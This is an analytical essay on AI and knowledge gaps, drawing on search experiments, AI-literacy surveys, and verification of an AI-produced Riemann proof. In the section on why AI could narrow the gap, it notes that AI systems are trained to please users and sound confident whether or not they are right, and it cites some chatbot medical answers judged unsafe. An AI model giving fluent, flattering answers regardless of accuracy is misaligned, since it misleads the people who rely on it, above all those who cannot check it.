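An experiment can make people's exposure more equal as well as record it. In *The Knowledge Gap in a High-Choice Media Environment*, Ulloa, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) randomly divided participants in Germany into three groups. They verbally encouraged one group to look for information about a policy, offered another a financial incentive to do so, and gave a control group neither. The policies were child support, the transition to renewable energy and the legalisation of cannabis, which differ in how complex and divisive they are. Tracking software recorded participants' browsing. According to the University of Konstanz's *Inequities in Online Information Seeking*, which appears to describe the same research, participants answered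 an initial survey, returned four months later for the experiment on child support, and took a knowledge test at the end.

Ulloa and colleagues estimated two effects. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average score of everyone who received encouragement minus the average score of the control group, whether or not they searched. The *local average treatment effect* is the effect of searching on people who searched because of the encouragement. In its simplest form,

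local average treatment effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ increase in the share of people who search

This assumes that the encouragement affects knowledge only by getting people to search. The invented numbers below show why a researcher studying the cause of a gap needs both estimates.

| | Effect of encouragement on correct answers | Increase in share who search | Effect of searching on correct answers |
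| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More educated | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Less educated, if fewer of them respond by searching | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Less educated, if they learn less from searching | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

In the middle and last rows, encouragement helps the less educated half as much as the more educated half. Getting more people to search would solve the problem in the middle row but not in the last.

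Ulloa and colleagues' findings are closest to the last row. The encouragement evened out how people searched, but the gains in knowledge were concentrated among people with more education or more prior knowledge of civics. The researchers describe this as "some support" for the knowledge gap hypothesis. These participants also appeared better at finding their way through search results, but the researchers added that exploratory analysis afterwards, so this is only a likely explanation for the uneven gains.

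They concluded that narrowing the gap takes more than motivation. The experiment favours that conclusion but does not rule motivation out. A person can open web pages for money without trying to remember them, and someone who already follows politics may read the same pages with more interest. The topic probably matters too. *Self-directed online information search can affect policy attitudes* (2025) reports experiments on the same three policies with 791 Germans, in which searching changed attitudes to child support and cannabis but not to the energy transition.

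Other researchers have tried to supply information, motivate people or train them, with mixed results:

- Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Nordstrom (2026), in *Access to Online Information is Not Sex Education*, studied a randomised trial that gave students in Malawian secondary schools access to Wikipedia. The students used it intensively and received nudges to look up correct information, yet nearly all of them kept serious misconceptions about pregnancy and HIV risk.
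- *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026) reports two experiments, each with about 500 people, on elephant conservation in Botswana. Showing people what they did not know led them to look for more information in both experiments and to learn more in the second.
- *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) reports that incentives made Americans better at checking and spotting misleading images. The people in the intervention groups had also seen a short guide to digital media literacy, so the incentive did not have to work alone.
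- *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a trial in which 2,666 German adults learned to check either a news source or a specific claim. Both kinds of training brought small improvements, some of which could have been due to chance.

Motivating people seems to work best when the task is narrow and they know how to do it. The Malawian students had a good source and reminders to use it but still did not find or absorb what they needed.

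### Whether the two results conflict

Wirz and colleagues attribute the gap to what people see, while Ulloa and colleagues found a gap even after the encouragement had made people's search behaviour similar. These results conflict only if people who search similarly see the same information, and they probably don't. Two people can each spend ten minutes searching for a child support reform, and one may open a clear summary of the bill while the other opens an argument on a forum. If the better educated really were better at navigating search results, their skill, rather than greater interest, led them to select more useful pages.

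The tasks also differed. A journalist has already chosen and ordered the facts in a news story about a virus, whereas a person searching for information about energy policy has to think of a query, choose among the results, judge the sources and combine the information. Less educated people may therefore learn well from prepared material but less well from material they have to find themselves. This explanation fits both studies, but they also differed in topic, urgency and method. To test it directly, researchers could randomly assign people to read prepared pages or to search for the same facts.

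Skill still affects how much people learn when everyone sees the same news. In *Moderation effects of language skills, residential tenure, and education on immigrants’ learning*, Medvedeva and Leshner (2022) gave news to 137 immigrants in the United States. Text widened the gaps between people with stronger and weaker language skills, and between those with more and less American education, while audiovisual news narrowed them. The gaps narrowed partly because more skilled people learned less from audiovisual news than from text. Yang and Grabe's comparison of printed and online news also suggests that a gap in processing depends partly on how well the format suits the reader.

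### What this predicts for a tool that answers questions

A chatbot finds and explains information when someone asks. Prior's argument implies that chatbots would widen gaps in knowledge of public affairs, because people who are not interested won't ask. Few people would ask how their government uses algorithms, for example, unless they already cared. The prediction is weaker for decisions about a person's own life. Someone who has just lost her food card has a strong reason to find out why, even if she rarely follows the news.

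The browsing study suggests that less educated people would learn at least as much as others from the answers they received, so the gap would depend mostly on who used the tool. If so, an institution could do more good by showing an explanation to everyone it refuses, as the portal did with its headlines, than by offering a chatbot that people must seek out.

The German search experiment implies that equal use would not be enough to close the gap. Whether an AI tool would narrow it depends on which skill the less educated lacked. If they had trouble choosing among search results, a tool that chooses for them should help. If they lacked the background knowledge to understand the policy, the tool would also have to detect this and explain more. Users would still need to know what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Neither study tests whether less educated people can tell when a fluent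 answer is wrong.

Early studies suggest that chatbots do not remove the need for effort. In British trials, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that chatbots and internet search produced equal average gains in political knowledge. But infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) summarises seven experiments in which chatbot users put in less effort than web searchers and reported shallower knowledge. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concluded from 397 conversations that people's engagement and confidence in their own ability mattered more than the chatbot's explanations. The Konstanz project also includes a group that uses an AI-powered search engine. If the gap between more and less educated people is smaller in that group than among people using ordinary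 search, difficulty finding information is probably an important part of the cause.

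## Arguments that AI will widen, narrow or shift the gap

Even if a chatbot did all the searching and explaining, its users would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. Some researchers expect this to widen the knowledge gap, because less educated people are less able to check the answer. Others think readily available explanations could narrow it. AI outputs could instead become so hard to follow that education makes little difference and nearly everyone depends on whoever runs the checks.

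### Why AI could widen the gap

Earlier research on digital inequality examined who had access to computers and the internet and how they used them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, Morisco (2026) expects that as AI tools spread, access will matter less and the ability to evaluate their answers will matter more. The paper assumes that better-educated people are more likely to question an answer and compare it with other sources, but offers no data for this. Morisco accepts that prior knowledge or digital skills may also matter.

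Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, gives a fuller account of why checking would be unequal. Put together, the two papers' reasoning has four premises:

1. AI answers contain errors, and the reader has to catch them.
2. Catching an error takes prior knowledge that the answer contradicts.
3. People with more education tend to have more of this knowledge.
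4. Help from AI does not replace it.

If all four are true, less educated people will benefit less from a chatbot than more educated people who use it equally often, because they will believe more of its mistakes. Kubsch therefore predicts that if all students in a class use AI in the same way, the gap between better- and less-prepared students will widen.

Kubsch supports the first premise with a study in which physicians judged 5 to 13 percent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. The rate is probably lower for the best current models but unlikely to be zero.

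He illustrates the second with a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The correct answer is that some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound as it deforms against the floor. If the AI answers that each bounce uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will notice the mistake. But the AI could instead cite the work-energy theorem and say that gravity does negative work on the rising ball and so dissipates some of its energy. To reject this answer, the student has to work out that gravity returns all of that energy on the way down.

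A student may also sense that something is wrong with an answer but accept it because its terminology is impressive. Kubsch therefore thinks that people need both knowledge and *epistemic vigilance*, by which he means evaluating what a source tells them before accepting it, and being willing to act on their doubts. He argues that people acquire this habit through education and scientific practice, which are unequally available. He also warns against treating all distrust as ignorance. Communities that science has harmed have reason to be suspicious of an authoritative scientific tone, though their suspicion can also lead them to reject sound answers.

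Kubsch argues that a user can't leave the checking to an AI, because each check produces another output that the user must accept or reject. Even if she asks more models, somebody still has to make the final judgement. He calls handing over that judgement "self-defeating".

This reply is not enough, because everyone eventually trusts something they cannot check, and Kubsch himself counts asking a teacher or consulting a textbook as proper scrutiny. A second source helps if it catches the first one's mistakes. If a chatbot is wrong one time in ten, and a second system independently misses one error in ten, only one answer in a hundred is both wrong and uncaught. If the second system makes all the same mistakes, it catches none of them and the figure stays at ten in a hundred. A reliable, independent checker could therefore replace much of the knowledge the user lacks, although the user would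 still have to know that she needed one and which one to trust.

The classroom evidence also supports Kubsch's prediction less than it first appears to. In one trial he describes, students could use the same AI whenever they wanted. The lowest achievers disengaged from it, while the highest achievers benefited. But when the researchers made its use compulsory and added hints, the lowest achievers gained most, so the gap seems to have come largely from students' choices about using it.

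### Why AI could narrow the gap

The argument for narrowing is that people with no adviser gain more from AI than people who already have a good one. An educated professional with a worrying symptom or a puzzling letter often has a friend who is a doctor or can afford a lawyer, while many other people have nobody to ask. AI can explain things to them cheaply, in their own language and at a level they understand. If this help makes them better able to evaluate and contest AI outputs, the gap narrows.

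In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*, Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues (2024) list several ways AI could narrow the gap, including translation, simplified summaries, audio versions for people with disabilities and content adapted to each person. They also warn that AI could spread misinformation and deepen existing inequalities, so they do not predict that the gap will narrow overall. Kubsch also accepts that advice fitted to a person's own situation once required an expert's time and now costs next to nothing.

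A clear explanation can be wrong, and clarity makes people more likely to believe it. Kubsch points out that people take fluent, confident speech as a sign of competence. In a human adviser it is some evidence of competence, because an adviser who is confidently wrong loses her reputation. But developers train AI systems to produce answers that users like, so the systems can sound confident whether or not they are right. Wrong answers may do the most harm to people with no other adviser, who gain the most from correct answers but have no other advice to check an answer against.

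Some simple arithmetic shows when the benefit is larger than the risk. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *b* the benefit of a correct answer, *h* the harm from believing a wrong one, and *c* the share of wrong answers that a person catches. If she believes every correct answer and catching an error costs nothing, her average gain from asking is

(1 − *e*)*b* − *e*(1 − *c*)*h*

Suppose that 5 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that a more educated person catches 80 percent of these while a less educated person catches 30 percent. Suppose also that the less educated person benefits more from each correct answer because she has no other adviser. She still gains more overall unless the harm from believing a wrong answer is more than 38 times the extra benefit she gets from a correct one. A poor explanation of a form rarely does that much harm, but wrong advice about chest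 pain or the deadline for an appeal easily could. So the same chatbot could narrow the gap on everyday questions and widen it on the most serious ones.

Workplace studies give the narrowing argument some support, because the least skilled workers gained most from AI help. Kubsch replies that these workers got quick feedback. A customer service agent who followed the AI's suggestion, for example, could see how the customer responded. He expects gaps to narrow where people want to perform a task and mistakes show up immediately, and to widen where people want to understand something and have only their own judgement to rely on. Using a chatbot to write an appeal falls between these cases, because a reviewer will judge the appeal, but perhaps months later, when it is too late to make a better argument.

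The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI help can replace prior knowledge, and the answer depends on the task. Bismillah Bee, who lost her food card because a computer matched her husband with a car owner, already knew the fact that proved the decision wrong. A chatbot could have explained what she didn't know, such as what official documents meant or how to appeal. It would help much less against a credit model that is inaccurate for people like her, since neither she nor the chatbot would have the lender's data. Medical questions are harder to classify because the patient knows her symptoms but not what they mean, and a chatbot can fill that gap only if it is reliable.

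### When almost nobody can follow the output

Both of these arguments assume that educated people can evaluate outputs that others cannot. But some outputs are too difficult for almost anyone to evaluate, so education gives little advantage. The gap between citizens then shrinks without anybody getting better at evaluation. People still have to decide whether to rely on these outputs, so they depend on whoever can check them. If only a few people or companies can check them, those few gain influence.

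A recent mathematical proof comes close to this situation. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. These zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge published no version for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said such a version would take more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000.

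The next day, Lean's users and developers certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they checked:

- **The statement.** The formal statement has to mean the same as the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had examined it carefully.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors.
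- **The match.** Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- **The proof.** Several independently written checking programs accepted every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The last safeguard was new. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, which led him to build one of the two formally verified checkers.

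Computers could do most of this work, but they could not decide whether the formal statement was the right one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's last theorem holds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the formal statement is false. A Lean expert would notice the error, but most other people would not.

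Some statements are much harder to check. A computer has verified a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, but the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He also looked at 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code and found that the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed so.

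Running the checks also takes a computer with a lot of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives instructions for repeating them with roughly 100 gigabytes, or about 50 by the fastest method. Universities have such machines, but few households do. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 500 gigabytes, so he depended on the company whose work he was checking. Checking the Riemann proof required less dependence on the company, because many outsiders could do it on their own machines.

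The proof changed little for most citizens, who could not have followed any proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It mainly affected mathematicians, who could no longer judge the argument by reading it. The gap between specialists and everyone else shrank because the specialists lost an advantage.

That loss may be temporary. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that within five days, another team at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide for human readers. The guide is still incomplete because it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others without fully proving any of them. But if such guides succeed, mathematicians will be able to follow the argument long before most other people can, so the old gap will return.

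However, a readable explanation may not match what the computer checked. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that three researchers found a mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The same could happen with a plain-language summary of any verified output, and a lay reader would have no way to notice.

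In one physics test, experts could still check the AI's answers, but only after the AI had exposed their own mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems and compared the results with experts' solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and the team doubted that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the AI was right each time.

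This makes disagreement with an expert a much weaker sign that an AI has made a mistake. It also weakens the claim in the widening argument that AI help cannot replace prior knowledge, because the AI's answers led people to errors they had missed. But these people were leading specialists who could recognise a mistake once they looked for it. A beginner who received two conflicting solutions would still have to guess which was right.

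### Checking benefit decisions and medical advice

A computer could verify the Riemann proof because mathematicians had already written down exactly what counted as correct, which nobody has done for most decisions about people's lives.

A programmer could write the rule for Bee's food card as "refuse the card if the household owns a car", and a computer could check whether a refusal follows from the rule and the household's file. The refusal of Bee's card would pass this check because her file listed a car, but the check could not reveal that the car belonged to somebody else.

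Writing the rule formally also creates the problem that Buzzard describes. Someone has to confirm that the code means the same as the law, and laws contain terms such as "disabled" and "reasonable" that officials and courts interpret case by case. Most claimants could not check the translation themselves. Machine checking could still catch arithmetic mistakes and wrongly applied limits, but a certificate that covered only these might make a wrong decision look more trustworthy than it was.

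Medical advice is even less like a mathematical proof, because a program can check only parts of it, such as whether a dose exceeds the published maximum or two drugs have a known interaction. Whether a rash can wait until Monday depends on probabilities, on facts the patient may not have mentioned, and on how much risk she is willing to take. Reasonable advice can also turn out badly, so a bad outcome does not prove that the advice was wrong.

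For advice and decisions of this kind, researchers can measure how often a system is wrong across many cases. That error rate gives a person some reason to trust or distrust the system, but she can't learn from it whether the system is wrong about her. She therefore depends on whoever collects the data, such as a regulator or outside evaluator, and gets much weaker assurance than mathematicians had about the Riemann proof.

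### Unequal access to the strongest models

Morisco's expectation that access will matter less is reasonable for basic chatbots, but the strongest models are not equally available, partly because of price. In the physics test, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.33 per problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, cost about 75 cents per problem but solved only 27 of the 50. GLM 5.3, also freely downloadable, solved 21.

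The cheaper model is a reasonable choice for someone who can recognise its mistakes. DeepSeek cost about $1.39 per correct answer and Astra about $2.37. But someone who could not tell which of DeepSeek's answers were wrong would have 23 wrong ones mixed in with 27 correct ones. People who are worse at checking therefore need the expensive model more, and many will also have less money to pay for it. The models probably differ much less on an easy task such as explaining a refusal letter. For harder work, Chandra and colleagues expect costs to rise and are concerned about equal access to physics research, which has traditionally needed little equipment.

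Companies also restrict some models for safety reasons. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The restriction should make little difference to a person contesting a benefit refusal. It matters more to a small charity or an independent researcher scrutinising claims about computer security or biological risk, because they may have weaker tools than the institutions they are questioning.

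### What would count as evidence

Kubsch proposes a test to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. Students would work on science problems with an AI that makes planned mistakes, without anyone telling them to look for errors. Each mistake would contradict something the student had already shown she knew, so a student who missed it would have failed to use her knowledge. He says his account would be refuted if students neither caught the AI's mistakes nor came to believe them, yet still learned a lot from it.

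To test the broader argument about education, researchers would need to give everyone the same tool and make sure they used it equally. The widening argument predicts that less educated people would still accept more wrong answers, and that an independent AI checker would barely reduce the difference. If the checker did close it, AI help would have substituted for the knowledge those people lacked.

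The argument that AI will narrow the gap needs evidence that less educated people gain more than others in their ability to judge new outputs or overturn wrong decisions, without also believing more errors. Evidence that they like chatbots or produce better work with them is not enough. The gains would also have to appear when people are free to ignore the tool, since a tool that works only when its use is compulsory will not help people who never open it.

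If people are coming to depend on those who run the checks, education should make little difference to who spots errors in the most difficult outputs, even when people have time and a reason to look. Whether people rely on an output should depend instead on who has checked it. The number of organisations able to check independently matters too. Dozens of people outside Anthropic could compile the Riemann proof, but an outsider could check a benefits algorithm only if the government handed over its code and records.

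## Surveys of who uses AI and who knows how it works

Whether AI widens the knowledge gap depends partly on who uses it and who understands it. Surveys measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether and how often people use AI tools (*use*), how well they think they understand them (*self-rated understanding*), and how many questions about them they answer correctly (*tested knowledge*). The argument that less educated people will catch fewer AI mistakes is about what people know, but most available figures measure use.

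### Who uses AI

In the United States, people with more education and income use AI much more. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers, that researchers at Northeastern University conducted between June and August 2026. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74 percent used AI for work at least once a month, compared with 30 percent of high school graduates. The respondents came from online panels rather than random selection. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population on education, age and other characteristics, but people who answer online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others with the same schooling.

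The US Census Bureau found a similar pattern in June 2025, when it asked people whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 29.6 percent of people who had not finished high school said yes, compared with 46.1 percent of those with a high school diploma. These figures overstate personal use because people who don't use AI still count if someone else in their household does.

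In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether they ever use AI chatbots, and 49 percent said they did (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew recruits its survey panel by randomly sampling addresses. *Americans and AI 2026* breaks down use by income and age, but not by education.

| Survey | What counts as use | Lower-use group | Higher-use group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
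| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | Using AI for work at least monthly | High school graduates: 30% | Graduate degree: 74% |
| USAFacts, June 2025 | Anyone in the household using AI in the past two months | Income under $25,000: 40.2% | Income of $150,000 or more: 76.7% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Ever using a chatbot | Lower income: 41% | Upper income: 66% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Ever using a chatbot | Aged 65 or over: 23% | Aged 18 to 29: 66% |

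The surveys agree on the direction of these gaps but not on how many people use AI. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 percent of American adults in a May 2026 Elon University poll said they had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew found a lower figure even though it counted everyone who *ever* uses a chatbot, not just weekly users. The difference probably reflects sampling and question wording as well as real growth. Comparing groups within one survey is therefore safer than comparing totals across surveys.

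Jobs explain some of the gap. In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily, according to Gallup's workplace surveys (*Artificial Intelligence*). Daily use was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services, but between 8 and 17 percent in the other seven industries. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) adds that workers who use AI are more likely to already have good-quality jobs. A software developer may therefore get years of practice with AI, and perhaps some training, that a hotel cleaner does not.

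The Northeastern data also suggest that the education gap in time saved comes more from who uses AI than from how many users benefit. Among all workers, 59 percent of those with a graduate degree said that AI saves them at least an hour a week, compared with 20 percent of high school graduates. Dividing these figures by the share of each group that uses AI monthly implies that about 80 percent of users with a graduate degree and 67 percent of users with a high school education save that much time. If high school graduates used AI at the same rate as people with graduate degrees, and two-thirds of those users still saved an hour a week, the gap would fall from 39 points to about 10.

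That calculation assumes that new users would benefit as much as current ones, who may have taken up AI because it suits their work. Time savings also don't show whether the work is correct, since a worker who accepts a wrong answer without checking it may save more time than one who catches the mistake.

In the Pew survey, six in ten people who do not use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third said not knowing how was. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. This fits Prior's emphasis on motivation, though some people who find chatbots confusing may say instead that they are not interested.

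All of these figures are from the United States, and gaps may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Comparing countries requires asking the same questions in each, so Gallup has developed questions about AI awareness, use and attitudes for its 2026 World Poll.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Some gaps in AI use have closed quickly. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to say they had used a chatbot. By February 2026, the figures were 50 percent for men and 47 percent for women. Gottfried and colleagues treat these as equal. People in their thirties and forties also caught up with those under 30.

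Pew changed its question in 2026, which makes the trend less certain. It had previously asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use one. A man who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have counted as a user under the old wording but might now say no. If men were more likely to have experimented early, the new wording would make the gap appear to close faster than it did.

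Men still use chatbots more often than women. In the same survey, 27 percent of men and 20 percent of women used them daily, which is about 54 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women who use chatbots at all. A gap in how much people use a tool can therefore remain after the gap in how many use it has closed.

This matters because frequent use is growing fast. Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, gives Gallup's figures for August 2025, which allow a comparison with the same month a year later:

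| Share of US employees using AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% |

The share using AI at least a few times a year grew by about a sixth, while the share using it daily grew by more than half. The share of all US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, which draws on polling by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. If frequent use stays concentrated in a few well-paid industries, experience with AI could become more unequal even as more people try it.

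These figures do not show whether the education gap is growing. Rainie and Anderson found that use had grown in every demographic group since early 2025, but the gap can widen even when use grows in every group. The Census and Northeastern surveys cannot be combined to show a trend either, because one counts households and the other counts workers. The gap in occasional use will probably narrow eventually, because use has less room to grow in a group where three-quarters already use AI than in one where fewer than a third do.

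Basic awareness of AI has already reached the kind of ceiling that Ettema and Kline described. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard nothing at all about AI fell from 15 percent in December 2022 to 3 percent in February 2026. Awareness of chatbots, a slightly more specific topic, still differs widely by income. In the 2026 survey, 20 percent of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4 percent of upper-income adults.

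### Confidence and tested knowledge

Having heard of chatbots, or feeling able to use one, is weak evidence of understanding them. About three in ten Americans under 30 told Pew that they were extremely or very confident using chatbots, compared with 6 percent of those aged 65 or over. Part of this gap arises because most older people do not use chatbots and so could not count as confident users. Among chatbot users, the figures are roughly 45 percent for the younger group and 26 percent for the older one. But a person can be good at getting answers from a chatbot without knowing how it produces them or when it is likely to be wrong.

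*Confident kids, cautious elders* (Chung, 2026), published in *New Media & Society*, reports a survey of 1,205 American adults, aged from 18 to over 65, about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Respondents first rated how well they understood how these algorithms select, rank and personalise content. Chung then measured their actual awareness of content filtering, automated decision-making, the use of personal data and algorithmic bias.

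Younger people rated their understanding significantly higher than older people did, but awareness was about the same at every age. A survey that asked only for self-ratings would have falsely indicated a knowledge gap between generations.

Chung calls the difference between what people believe they know and what they can demonstrate *algorithmic knowledge confidence*. Young adults tended to be overconfident and older adults underconfident. Chung attributes this to people mistaking familiarity for understanding. For example, someone who scrolls through TikTok every day finds its recommendations easy to follow and concludes that she knows how they work. The more platforms people used daily, the more their self-ratings exceeded their actual awareness, and the number of platforms used accounted for a meaningful share of the link between age and overconfidence.

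She interviewed people only once, so the survey cannot show that heavy use causes overconfidence. People who are already confident with technology might join more platforms. Self-ratings and awareness scores also come from different questions, so the comparison is weaker evidence for how overconfident young people are than for the finding that they are more confident than older people with the same level of knowledge.

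If familiarity breeds confidence, frequent chatbot users may also overrate their understanding. Since better-educated workers use AI most, surveys that ask people to rate their own understanding could then exaggerate how much more these workers know than others. The study does not establish this, because chatbots differ from social media feeds. A chatbot's mistakes are sometimes obvious, which might make regular users more cautious.

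Good evidence on how tested knowledge of AI varies with education is much harder to find than evidence on use. An older Norwegian survey by Gran, Booth and Bucher found that less educated people were less aware of algorithms, but it asked people to rate their own awareness, and such ratings were misleading about age in Chung's data. Research on other subjects shows that better-educated people know more about most uncontested topics, which gives some reason to expect a real gap for AI. The size of that gap is uncertain, partly because researchers do not agree on what to test. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviewed the field and concluded that it was growing quickly but had no cohesive framework, so scores from different studies may measure different things.

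Whether people lack knowledge or confidence affects what would help them. If less educated people know less about AI, they need information. But if they know as much as others and doubt themselves, as older people seemed to in Chung's survey, they may accept a wrong decision because they assume the system is right. A leaflet explaining machine learning would then do little to help.

### Awareness of automated decisions

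Someone who knows a lot about chatbots may not know that an algorithm scored her loan application. When Pew asked Americans what kind of AI first came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent named robots or science fiction, and 1 percent gave an answer about work and jobs. Pew had no separate category for decisions about credit or benefits. Respondents associated AI more with tools they use than with decisions made about them, though they may well know that AI is also used for such decisions.

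Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, one in five American employees did not know whether their organisation had integrated AI tools. That share had not changed from earlier quarters, although the share who said their organisation had integrated AI rose from 41 to 47 percent in a single quarter. Some who gave a definite answer were probably wrong, since an employer can use AI to rank job applicants without telling the rest of the staff.

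To measure whether people know when an AI system has made a decision about them, researchers would have to start from an institution's records, choose people whose cases a system had decided, and ask them how they thought the decision was made. Asking people whether an AI system has ever made a decision about them would not work, because anyone who does not know will answer no. Comparing the answers by education would show whether awareness, the first step in challenging a decision, differs between groups.

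People can sometimes contest a decision without knowing that AI was involved. Someone whose benefits stop can argue on appeal that her income is below the limit, whether a computer or a clerk made the mistake. But she cannot object to a model's rule, or to the use of the system at all, if she does not know that the system exists. Low awareness therefore probably hinders challenges to rules more than challenges to individual results. It does the most harm when people do not learn of the decision itself, as when Telangana cancelled food cards without notice.

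### What a knowledge score leaves out

Knowing facts about AI is different from being able to judge a particular output. A student may correctly answer that chatbots sometimes invent information and still believe an invented deadline for her appeal, because nothing about the date looks wrong. Bismillah Bee could spot the error in her own case without knowing those facts. A general test of *AI literacy*, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, could therefore overestimate the student's ability to catch the mistake that affects her and underestimate Bee's.

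Knowledge does not necessarily lead to action either. In *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025), young American adults who knew more about social media algorithms worried more about misinformation but were less likely to correct it or engage with opposing views. Chung suggests that they may feel they have little power over what the algorithms do. People have a much stronger motive to appeal against the loss of their own benefits than to correct a stranger's post, but those who understand a system well may also understand how hard it is to change. In *Unpacking the Relationship Between Algorithmic Literacy and Misinformation*, Correa, Valenzuela and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence that digital literacy protects people from misinformation as mixed, partly because both literacy and misinformation take several forms.

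Surveys are also a poor way to detect over-reliance. Rainie and Anderson report that 39 percent of language model users felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, but this figure includes only users who have noticed a problem. Someone who believes every wrong answer because it sounds right has no reason to say she relies on AI too much, so she would answer the same way as a careful user who checks everything.

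## Experiments on who learns and performs better with AI help

In an experiment at Chapman University in California, 170 students each wrote one essay with AI and one without. Forster, Kee and Li (2025, *Data for the project "From digital divide to equity-enhancing diffusion"*) analysed the writing quality by computer. AI helped all the students, but the less skilled writers gained more. The researchers found no evidence that skilled writers used AI in more sophisticated ways, which counts against the idea that people who are already ahead will benefit more from AI.

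Comparisons like this can exaggerate how much AI help narrows the gap between weaker and stronger writers. If researchers rank students by a single unaided essay, some will rank near the bottom because they had a bad day, and they would have done better on another essay even without AI. The best writers also have less room to improve.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. KQED describes research at a university where, after ChatGPT came out, writing improved most among "linguistically disadvantaged" students. The gap between them and stronger English speakers disappeared, and sometimes reversed. This may be because stronger writers used ChatGPT less. The gap closed mostly among students of higher socioeconomic status, so a gap in language skill can close while a gap between social groups remains.

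### Who gains most at work

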